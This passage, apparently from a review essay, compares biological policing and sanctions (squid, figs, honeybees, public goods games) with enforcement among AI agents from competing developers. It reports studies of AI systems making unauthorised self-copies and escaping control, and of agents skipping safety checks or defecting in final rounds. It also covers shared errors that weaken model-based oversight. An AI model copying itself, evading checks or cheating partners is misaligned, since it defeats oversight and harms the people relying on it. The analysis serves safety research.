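Squid also seem to keep accepting new bacteria until they have housed some that glow. Koch and colleagues used antibiotics to clear the squid's light organs after five or ten days and then offered new glowing bacteria. None of the 39 squid that had housed glowing bacteria took up the new ones, while 23 of the 25 that had housed dark bacteria did.

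Ågren and colleagues conclude from the squid that "coinheritance is not a requirement" for an alliance as cooperative as a single organism. The experiment supports the claim about inheritance, because the squid gets its bacteria from the sea, and mutants that made no light failed to persist even without a better strain to compete with them. It gives weaker support to the comparison with a single organism, because a strain that glowed at 90% of normal brightness would be a harder test. The squid also holds nearly all the power, because a bacterium that gets too little from its squid has no comparable way to make the squid give more.

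### Frederickson's doubt about cheats

Bacteria that don't glow are rare in wild squid, according to *Impact and Influence of the Natural Vibrio-Squid Symbiosis in Understanding Bacterial–Animal Interactions*. This could mean that sanctions work, or that cheating was always rare. Frederickson, who had developed the contract-theory argument with Weyl, examined the second possibility in a 2013 review of yuccas, figs and legumes, and concluded that cheats in these systems are too uncommon to have selected for sanctions. Plants may have dropped unproductive flowers and put fewer resources into unproductive roots long before any partner cheated, in which case these partnerships were stable from the start.

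Cheats may be uncommon because sanctions work. Figs offer a test of this because the strength of sanctions varies between species. Pollen-free wasps were about ten times as common in the species with the weakest sanctions as in the other actively pollinated species.

The passively pollinated figs provide better evidence. All six species dropped figs that had received neither wasps nor pollen, which is the general habit Frederickson's account relies on. Yet the two passively pollinated species kept figs that contained wasp eggs but no pollen. These species belong to the oldest fig lineage, and their wasps can hardly avoid carrying pollen. Sanctions against pollen-free wasps appeared only in species whose wasps could cheat by skipping a step in pollination, as one would expect if cheating, or the risk of it, had shaped the trees' response. But two species from one lineage are a small sample,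 and they differ from the others in more than how their wasps pollinate.

Defenders of sanctions accept part of Frederickson's case. Jandér and colleagues (2016) write that sanctions often co-opt mechanisms the host already had, and Jandér and Herre suspect that trees drop unpollinated figs mainly to direct resources to figs that benefit them more. In legumes, strains that fix little or no nitrogen are common in some soils, but this may not count against Frederickson, because a strain that gains nothing from failing to fix nitrogen is not a cheat. The mutants in mixed nodules are better evidence that a strain can benefit from fixing little or no nitrogen.

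Frederickson is probably right that most of these responses began as routine maintenance, but cheats might still spread without them. Removing the plant's response and following the bacteria for many generations would test this directly.

### Changing the route between hosts

Other experimenters have changed how symbionts reach new hosts without altering the host's responses. James Bull and his colleagues worked with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Many can spread either by escaping to infect other bacteria or by passing to a bacterium's offspring when it divides. According to the science writer Zimmer, the team created conditions that favoured the second route, and the viruses became much milder within a few dozen generations. In such conditions, a virus that slows its host's growth is passed on to fewer offspring, so milder viruses can spread even if the bacteria cannot punish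 harmful ones.

In 2006, Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox reported a similar experiment with algae that live inside jellyfish. When the algae could spread only by infecting new hosts, they evolved to multiply and disperse faster, and their jellyfish grew more slowly and reproduced less. In nature, jellyfish also get these algae mostly from seawater, yet the algae usually help their hosts. Something other than transmission from parent host to offspring must therefore keep them cooperative, and host control is one candidate.

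The two experiments are good evidence that shared fate can reduce harm without policing, and that harm can return quickly when symbionts are free to move. Neither experiment tested whether sanctions would have prevented the harm from returning.

### Honeybee policing and the workers that escape it

Policing among relatives is easier to test because experimenters can move eggs between colonies. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher placed male eggs laid by workers and by queens in honeybee colonies that had a queen. The workers removed nearly all the worker-laid eggs within a day but left many of the queen-laid ones. Christian Pirk and colleagues objected in 2004 that worker-laid eggs are less likely to hatch, so the bees might only be removing dead eggs. These experiments show that workers can tell the two kinds of egg apart, but not why this ability evolved.

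In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of wasps and bees. According to Jandér and Herre's summary, egg-laying workers are rarer in species where nestmates are more likely to kill their eggs. In colonies with a queen, workers that were more closely related to each other laid more eggs, the opposite of what relatedness alone would predict. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing lapses, close relatives laid fewer. This fits Frank's model, in which relatives need less policing, although some other difference between the species could also explain the pattern.

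Honeybee policing is usually very effective, but Ågren and colleagues report that some worker lineages lay eggs that escape it, and that these lineages can destroy colonies and devastate apiaries. The best known is a clone of the Cape honeybee of South Africa, whose workers can produce daughters without mating. It has spread through the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, where its members lay eggs and do little work. Workers that police eggs by recognising some sign of their origin cannot stop a lineage that can imitate the sign. Sharp and Foster's simulated hosts lost control of their symbionts in the same way.

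In vertebrates, an individual that experimenters cause to "cheat" may itself be punished. Ågren and colleagues cite an experiment on superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds, in which breeding males punished helpers that experimenters had prevented from helping. Punishment can also change an animal's later behavior, as it does in the cleaner fish of coral reefs, which eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes bite these clients instead. Jandér and Herre report that a client that punishes a cheating cleaner gets better service from it in later encounters. The wasp that a fig tree punishes is already dead, so the tree's sanctions can only affect which wasps leave descendants.

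### People who can pay to punish

People change their behaviour when others punish them, even among strangers. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this in 2002 with 240 students who played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 units of money per round. Each unit paid into the pot returned 0.4 units to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. In some rounds, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 unit to make any of them lose 3. The groups changed after every round so that no two players met twice.

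In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the players contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. In the last round without it, about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer. The players knew they would never meet the same people again, so those who paid to punish cheats could expect only other people to benefit if the cheats behaved better afterwards.

Models of policing don't easily explain this, because in them the police need a stake in the group's future. The players may have brought habits from ordinary life, where people meet again and hear about each other. Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, argues that people carry responses from their own communities into experiments where those responses may serve no purpose. If so, the game shows that punishment can make strangers cooperate, but not that strangers without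 such habits would start to punish.

Each unit of money spent on punishment also lowers the group's total by 4, because the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 3. A player who switches from contributing nothing to contributing 20 adds 12 to that total. Three units of punishment therefore break even if they lead to one extra full contribution, and they leave the group poorer if contributions don't rise.

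Sanctions achieve very little in some places. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with students in 16 cities around the world, but kept each group together for ten rounds. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from about 18 units in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Players everywhere punished people who contributed less than they did, but in some cities they also punished people who contributed as much or more, which the three economists called antisocial punishment. Some of it was probably revenge by players who had been punished for contributing little. It was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weaker, although a comparison of students in 16 cities can't establish that these were the causes.

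The power to punish doesn't enforce cooperation where generous players get punished as well as cheats. A root nodule can't retaliate against a plant, nor an egg against the worker that eats it. But players in a public goods game are equals, so anyone who can punish a cheat can also be punished by one. Models that allow only cooperators to punish leave out this danger.

Most modern societies leave much of their punishment to police and courts. Kümmerli tested Frank's theory using the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run their own police under a common criminal code. He used similarity among a canton's residents as a stand-in for relatedness, and rated it higher in cantons with small populations and few foreigners. In 2009, Appenzell Innerrhoden, with 15,700 residents, recorded about 27 crimes per 1,000 people, while Geneva, with 453,300 residents, recorded 141. Geneva also spent about 790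 francs per person on police, compared with about 240 in Appenzell Innerrhoden.

Across all the cantons, greater similarity was correlated with less crime after Kümmerli controlled for police spending (−0.81 in 2009), and with less police spending (−0.54). Both results agree with the theory. In any one year, though, cantons that spent more on police had more crime, probably because crime leads cantons to spend more. Kümmerli therefore looked at changes between 2005 and 2007. Recorded crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 people in the 16 cantons that raised police spending and rose by 1.8 in the six that cut it. The difference was only just statistically significant.

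Kümmerli reads this as full support for the theory but warns that correlations can't establish causes. The stand-in for relatedness is a more serious weakness. Most residents of even the smallest canton are not close kin, so Frank's *r* is close to zero everywhere in Switzerland. Kümmerli suggests that people may still respond to similarity because it once indicated kinship, or that people in small communities behave better because they expect to meet again. The second explanation doesn't depend on kinship. Large cantons also have cities, whose commuters and visitors add to the recorded crime but not to the resident count. The spending figures are better evidence that police can reduce crime among unrelated people. They don't show that such people would pay for police voluntarily, because Swiss residents fund them through taxes.

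## What relatedness, reproduction and selection mean for AI systems

A sanction can make a cheat behave better later or leave it with fewer descendants. In models of policing, success means leaving more descendants. AI agents have no offspring in the ordinary sense, so whether the biology applies to them depends on what multiplies instead, who loses when a partner punishes an agent, and whether that loss makes cheating rarer.

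### What multiplies, and who pays for cheating

A large language model is a file of numbers that a developer sets by training. The developer can run thousands of copies at once, and each running copy, or instance, usually stops when its task ends. An agent combines the model with instructions, a memory and tools. The agent's owner can copy and edit these additions without changing the model.

Natural selection needs variants that pass on their differences and leave different numbers of copies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that AI already meets these conditions, because people can copy models, models differ, and people reuse the ones that perform well. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, instead describes today's language models as "persistence without descent", because developers keep updating a system that persists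 but has no independent offspring. Rainey adds that firms vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. They might start to if an AI system held a firm's routines and decision rules and people could copy that system into new firms.

Cheating can spread even when the cheater can't reproduce independently, just as a virus spreads by using a host to copy itself. Something other than the model can also multiply. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking five properties to see whether an AI system can become a lineage: whether it can start new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist, whether they vary, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether the system can act on the outside world. On this view, a habit of cheating could pass from agent to agent in a set of instructions while every model stayed the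 same.

| Possible unit | How it multiplies or grows | What counts as success | What a sanction can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Someone starts another | Finishing the task | Nothing once the task ends |
| Instructions, memory and tools | Owners copy and edit them | Continued use | Use, if the owner blames them |
| Model | The developer runs more copies | A larger share of tasks | Use, if firms avoid the model |
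| Firm that runs the agent | It gains business | Profit | Money, orders or access |
| Developer | It gains customers | Revenue | Revenue, if many customers lose |

Suppose a supplier's agent skips a safety check, and the retailer's agent moves its orders elsewhere for a month. The instance that skipped the check has already stopped running. The supplier loses the orders and may rewrite its agent's instructions or switch to another model. The model's developer may never hear about it. If the supplier is one of 10,000 customers who pay the same amount, the developer would lose only 0.01% of its revenue even if the supplier left for good.

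The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This describes a single task well. Over thousands of tasks, though, customers may renew contracts for models that earn them more, and some of those earnings may come from deception. The model would still have no stake of its own, but its continued use would then depend on those results.

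Partners could sanction a model by refusing to deal with any agent that runs on it. The developer would lose a great deal, but so would honest firms that use the same model, much as cooperative bacteria suffer when a plant shuts down a nodule they share with cheats. A cheating firm could also quickly switch to another model and give it the same instructions. Sanctioning the model therefore targets the cause of the cheating only if the cheating comes from the model's training rather than the firm's instructions.

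### Does retraining act like selection?

Most training adjusts a single set of parameters, step by step, to raise a score. It doesn't require a population in which some variants leave more copies than others. Rainey compares retraining to Lamarckian inheritance, in which an organism passes on traits it acquired during its life.

Some methods are closer to selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result on programming tasks. Agents that score well are more likely to become parents of further versions, though people still choose the tasks they are scored on.

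Unlike natural selection, a developer can remove an advantageous trait. For example, a developer who notices that an agent skips checks can train it to stop, even if skipping them earned money. Boudry points out that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by training it out, and calls this domestication at work.

But a developer can only train away behaviour it detects. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. An agent that cheats in one task out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without cheating, but it would cheat about 100 times in a million real tasks.

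Boudry replies that animal breeders also selected outward traits for millennia without understanding the underlying biology. The comparison works for traits that breeders can measure directly. A farmer selecting cows for milk can measure the milk, but a test of honesty measures only how an agent behaves during the test. The symbionts in Sharp and Foster's simulations exploited the same weakness by faking what their hosts checked.

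Developers and owners both select agents, and owners may select for profit alone. Suppose one version of an agent skips safety checks and earns 11 a month, while another performs them and earns 10. If firms copy the versions in proportion to their earnings, the first grows from 1% of all agents to half in about 48 months. If every firm can see the earnings and switches to the more profitable version, this takes one month. The first version can spread even if no firm wants unsafe goods or knows why that version earns more.

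### Breeders, ecosystems and domesticated AI

Boudry's dispute with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry began with *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), a paper on AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" conditions, where people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" conditions, where selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens.

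Müller and colleagues argue that ecosystem conditions reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, in Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites appeared, and so did parasites of the parasites, although nobody had designed them to cheat. However, Tierra's programs ran in a closed environment, and Müller and colleagues claim only that current methods are moving AI closer to ecosystem conditions.

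Boudry responded in July 2026 that AI is still thoroughly domesticated. A year earlier, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, a view set out in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Companies, customers and regulators mostly favour obedient and helpful systems, so selection need not produce selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich accept in their paper *The Selfish Machine* that the danger would be grave if highly capable AI systems reproduced and competed without human supervision.

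Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication is a safe precedent. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which didn't help the animals escape control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), AI developers select for intelligence, which may make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry answers that chess programs play far better than people and are no harder to control than before. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may send messages, spend money and run code.

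Boudry mainly argues that greater ability doesn't create a drive to dominate, and that such a drive would have to come from programming or from many generations of blind selection. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this ability did not evolve but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

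They also disagree about what would happen after an escape. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control selects for systems that can get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects an arms race that neither side finally wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. The warning also applies to policing. The Cape honeybee clone spread because its eggs escaped inspection, and punishing cheats may likewise leave firms with the ones they can't detect.

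For agents that work for competing firms, the most relevant part of the dispute is who breeds them. Müller and colleagues note that users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify AI systems, and that markets may reward speed over safety. Boudry replies that AI systems are still being bred even if many people do the breeding, just as thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes. This variety of breeders should make it less likely that every AI system becomes selfish in the same way.

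The comparison with dogs is less reassuring when every breeder wants the same thing. A shepherd and a hunter need different dogs, but a retailer and a supplier both want an agent that leaves them with more money. Boudry accepts that people with bad intentions can breed AI for harmful purposes, but ordinary owners could also end up with agents that cheat, simply by keeping whichever ones earn the most. Boudry may be right that AI won't run wild, but agents from competing firms could still cheat each other, because domestication makes an agent useful to its owner without making it fair to the owner's rivals.

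### People and AI as one organism

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that growing dependence could turn people and AI into a single unit on which selection acts, and they compare this with the origin of the complex cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible division of labour in which people supply reproduction and energy and AI becomes the centre for information.

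Such an organism would need some form of inheritance. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that copying algorithms from parents' devices to their children's would be enough. Families whose AI helped them have more children would then pass on the AI along with their genes, a form of vertical transmission. Developers of today's commercial models can instead offer an update to millions of unrelated users at once, so a model's success doesn't depend on how many children those users have.

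In the 2026 paper, Rainey also considers AI systems that reproduce independently and form egalitarian unions with people. Because the partners' interests could diverge, Rainey expects that policing, sanctions or partner choice would be needed to keep them aligned. Rainey also warns that people might end up subordinate, as mitochondria did. The partners in this scenario are people and AI, not the AI systems of two competing companies.

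Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, look to the major evolutionary transitions for forms of organisation that encourage AI systems to keep producing new behaviour. They mention policing only as a burdensome response to selfish genes, cancer and workers that reproduce. They also note that clever parts are more useful to a larger whole but harder to control, and that the parts often become simpler over evolutionary time. Firms can hardly simplify AI agents whose cleverness is the reason for using them.

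The same paper describes human societies as a partial exception. People cooperate through language and institutions, but they move freely between overlapping groups and haven't fused into a larger organism. Reputation, punishment and economic incentives bring their interests closer together. Agents that work for several firms and can change partners are more like people than organelles in this respect.

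These works help test the analogy between AI and evolution, but none of them is about policing between AI systems from different developers. Müller and colleagues write about human control over AI, Rainey and Hochberg about unions between people and AI, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues about innovation. Applying the theory of policing to competing developers therefore requires a separate argument.

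### Designers can install enforcement first

The largest difference between evolution and engineering is that engineers can plan ahead. Selection favours a new form of policing only if it benefits the first individuals that have it. Engineers can give every agent in a group the same means of enforcement before any of them gains from it.

The policing model shows how much a group of agents could gain if designers made all of them police at once. In a group of 100 unrelated agents with a fixed policing cost of 0.1, competition leaves each agent with a payoff of 0.01 when none of them police. If all of them police fully, each gets 0.9. Evolution can't start this shift, because the first agent to police would recover only about a tenth of its costs.

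But competing companies must still choose to install the policing and to keep it. If one firm removed it from its own agent while the other 99 kept theirs, that firm would save the 0.1 and the group's output would fall by only 1%, so the firm's payoff would rise from 0.9 to 0.99. In the group of five, a member that stopped policing was worse off. Developers can therefore get policing started by design in a group of any size, but in a large group each firm still gains by leaving the policing to the others.

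Something outside the group could prevent this, such as a regulator or a technical standard that firms must meet to take part. Rana and Singh propose requiring developers to record how their agents descend from earlier versions. They also propose revocable signatures for agents and independent logs of risky actions. These measures are meant to stop AI from evolving out of control, but the signatures and logs would also help firms identify and exclude agents that cheat.

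Without such a rule, a company has good reason to install only the enforcement that pays for itself. Evolution imposes a similar condition, though a company can also invest in enforcement that will pay only later. Evolved policing can develop from behavior that first served another purpose. Plants, for example, may have closed poor root nodules to save food long before this acted as a sanction against cheats. Similarly, a retailer may stop using an unreliable supplier's agent just to avoid further losses, without any agreement among firms to punish.

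### How unrelated are models from different developers?

Developers train their models separately, but the models can turn out surprisingly alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It compared each pair only on questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right.

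One dataset contained 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. Accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company in the first dataset and a smaller one in the second. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by about 13 points in the first dataset and 5 in the second. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim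 and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had already used shared errors to sort models into families.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. They measured similarity as

*κ* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ),

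where *c*ₒ is how often two models agree and *c*ₑ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree on 81.3% of the questions, nearly always because both were right. If they actually agree on 90%, *κ* is (0.9 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Goel and colleagues also take into account how probable each model considers every option, so that two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

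*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of them. A panel of models from different developers may therefore catch fewer mistakes than its size suggests.

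Similar judgements can also affect partner choice. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a language model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interviews. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. Part of the difference may be justified agreement about weak applicants. But if agents chose business partners in the same way, most other firms might also reject a firm that one model wrongly judged to be a cheat. Real cheats would also find it harder to find new victims, provided the models recognised them.

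### Shared text and hidden traits

The similarity probably arises partly because developers train on much of the same public text. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same basic architecture shared more errors, but they did not measure how much training text any two models had in common. An effect of shared text is therefore plausible but hard to separate from the effect of similar training methods.

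Models can also learn from each other. A developer may train a model on a rival model's answers, possibly by accident, because language models already write much of what appears on the internet. Goel and colleagues tested deliberate training of this kind, using answers labelled by a weaker model to train a stronger one. Across 12 pairs, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had differed more to begin with. However, learning from each other's answers may also make models more alike.

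Some traits can pass between models through text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

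Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits pass from teacher to student mainly when both start from the same underlying model. Separately trained models from rival developers should therefore be less exposed to this than two versions of one model. But if two competing firms adapt the same freely available model, their systems could still pass hidden traits to each other.

It is unclear how general the effect is. LoRA, the method in the 2026 paper's title, trains a small set of added numbers instead of changing the whole model. If the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it depends on how a developer trains the student as well as on a shared starting point. This explanation is harder to test on OpenAI's models, which produced some of the clearest results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

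### Models that judge their own kind

To detect cheats, firms may use one model to check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. This happens because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as correct. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong when they got the question wrong themselves.

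Goel and colleagues had 9 judges decide whether free-text answers from 39 models were right, without showing the judges the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

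In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, with 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%.

Judges thus favour models like themselves, but this needn't involve loyalty or even recognition, since a shared blind spot is enough to cause it. Using a judge from another developer may help, but it may still share many errors with the model it checks. It would be better to choose judges by how much their mistakes differ from those of the models they check.

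These experiments tested knowledge, not cheating. A judge that doesn't know a point of law may still notice that an agent failed to contribute its share. The bias matters more where cheating looks like poor work. If an agent approves a safety check after examining only half the goods, a judge that would have missed the same defects has no reason to object.

### Similar models with rival owners

AI systems can be similar without sharing interests. If a buyer and a seller negotiate a price through copies of one model, the copies have identical weights, but every dollar saved for the buyer is a dollar less for the seller. Models from three developers can share an interest if one firm uses them all in its warehouse, since they work for the same owner. Under Hamilton's rule, helping a relative spreads copies of the helper's genes, but helping a model that gives the same answers to exam questions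 does not spread copies of the model that helps.

Relatedness could have a closer equivalent among AI models if customers chose models by how well their users did on average. Suppose 30% of the agents in a market run on the same model. If agents meet at random, each of them meets another copy 30% of the time, which is no more often than chance, so relatedness is 0 even though the copies are identical. If firms mostly deal with others that use the same model, and each copy meets another 65% of the time, relatedness is (0.65 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.5.

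A version of the model that performed a safety check could then spread even if the check left its user 0.45 worse off and the partner 1 better off, because 0.5 × 1 − 0.45 is greater than zero. Its users would lose something when it performed checks, but they would also receive checks more often than users of other models.

An individual customer would still do better by telling its own agent to skip the check. The developer gains when its customers on both sides of a deal do well, but each customer gains only from its own side. Mitochondrial and nuclear genes conflict over pollen production for a similar reason. An agent may therefore face a conflict between its developer's interests and its customer's even when its partner is an exact copy.

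Helping a partner that runs on a rival developer's model doesn't favour the helper's own model, so the helper's developer has no more reason than the owner to want the check done. Shared errors also don't show how the two agents will treat each other, because models that give the same answers to exam questions can differ widely in how readily they cooperate.

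## How mixed-developer groups behave without sanctions

Researchers often use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to measure how readily a model cooperates. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets none. Defecting therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. Because the game repeats, the other player can retaliate by defecting later. This is a mild sanction, since it withholds a benefit, but the players cannot fine or expel each other.

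Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A player that always cooperates gets 30 points, one that always defects gets 14, and one that defects only in the last round gets 32. Retaliation makes defecting early unprofitable but can't deter defecting in the last round.

Many experiments pair a model with a copy of itself, which hides the risk of exploitation. If a model always responds the same way to the same situation, the two copies make the same moves and neither can exploit the other. Two copies that cooperate get 3 points each per round, but the same model gets nothing in a round when it cooperates and another developer's model defects.

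### A wide spread between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including ten cooperation games. Average cooperation in those ten ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas.

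| Model | Average cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

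The averages are not quite comparable, because the models faced different opponents. Affonso had 16 mostly cheap models play each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine stronger models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, and only once in each combination. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it was responding to, and GPT-5 Nano's in only 31%. The models partly caused this difference themselves, since tit-for-tat answers defection with defection. But if Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated 31% of the time, and it had responded as it usually did, it would have cooperated in only about 32% of rounds. A fairer comparison is how often each model cooperated after its opponent did, which was 92.8% for Opus 4.6 and 2.1% for GPT-5 Nano.

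The last two columns show how much of the cooperation depended on retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also dropped to zero, and GPT-4.1 came close. A supplier's agent that behaved like this would be reliable until the last delivery under a contract. Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the tenth round as in the ninth, whereas people typically cooperate in only 10–20% of final rounds. Affonso suggests that models like Opus 4.6 treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

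Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of how much a model cooperates. The developer is a fairly good predictor for Anthropic, whose four strongest models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, although its two cheap models did so only about 40% of the time. OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's six from 8.3% to 56.8%, so a firm would learn little about how much a partner's agent cooperates from knowing only that it runs on an OpenAI or Google model.

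Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Neither company's rates moved steadily in one direction, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7%. This complicates partner choice, because a firm may pick a cooperative partner whose behavior then changes greatly after a routine upgrade.

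Only the 16 mostly cheap models played each other. Most cooperated with other models about as much as with their own copies, or less, and cooperative models cooperated less with models that defected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 50-round games between older open models. Two large models could cooperate throughout, but any larger model paired with the small Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected, stopped cooperating too.

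A player that responds to cheating by no longer cooperating hurts only the cheat when there are two players, but in a larger group that shares a resource, it also hurts the members who were doing their part.

### Five developers' models share a river and an orchard

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five agents running models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu into one simulated world. The agents could not talk to each other and knew only their own scores. They played five trials of up to 400 steps in the same world and carried their notes from one trial to the next.

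In the first game, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating, and anyone can eat the apples that result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning, and its share of the work grew over the trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. In one run, Claude's agent wrote "D never cleans" in its notes but carried on cleaning. The mixed group collected more apples than any team of five copies of one model, except the all-Claude team. But the models that cleaned least gained most, and Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies.

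Cleaning for everyone may still have been better for Claude than leaving the river dirty. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues told copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to care either about the whole group or only about their own scores. One group-minded agent among four selfish ones earned more than an agent in an all-selfish group of five, because apples grow only if someone cleans. The lone policer in Frank's group of five was in a similar position. This arrangement can last while the contributor has no better option, but it won't last if owners compare the agents' earnings and replace the one that cleans.

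In the second game, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents have to leave some on the trees. A team of five Claudes kept its orchard productive much longer than other teams did, but never for a full trial. The mixed group's orchard collapsed as fast as the orchards of teams made up of the other models. Claude's agent learned that its rivals took most of the apples it spared, and it stopped sparing them, writing after one trial that "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile".

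One generous agent can achieve more in the river game than in the orchard. Other agents can ignore an agent that cleans the river, but they can't easily undo its work. In the orchard, they can take any apples that one agent spares. When Guo and colleagues ran the GPT-6 Luna test in the orchard, selfish agents earned more than group-minded ones no matter how many of their neighbours were group-minded. A service that benefits everyone once somebody has done it, such as a safety check, is more like the river. A limited stock, such as a shared budget of computing time, is more like the orchard, and the case for some kind of enforcement is stronger there.

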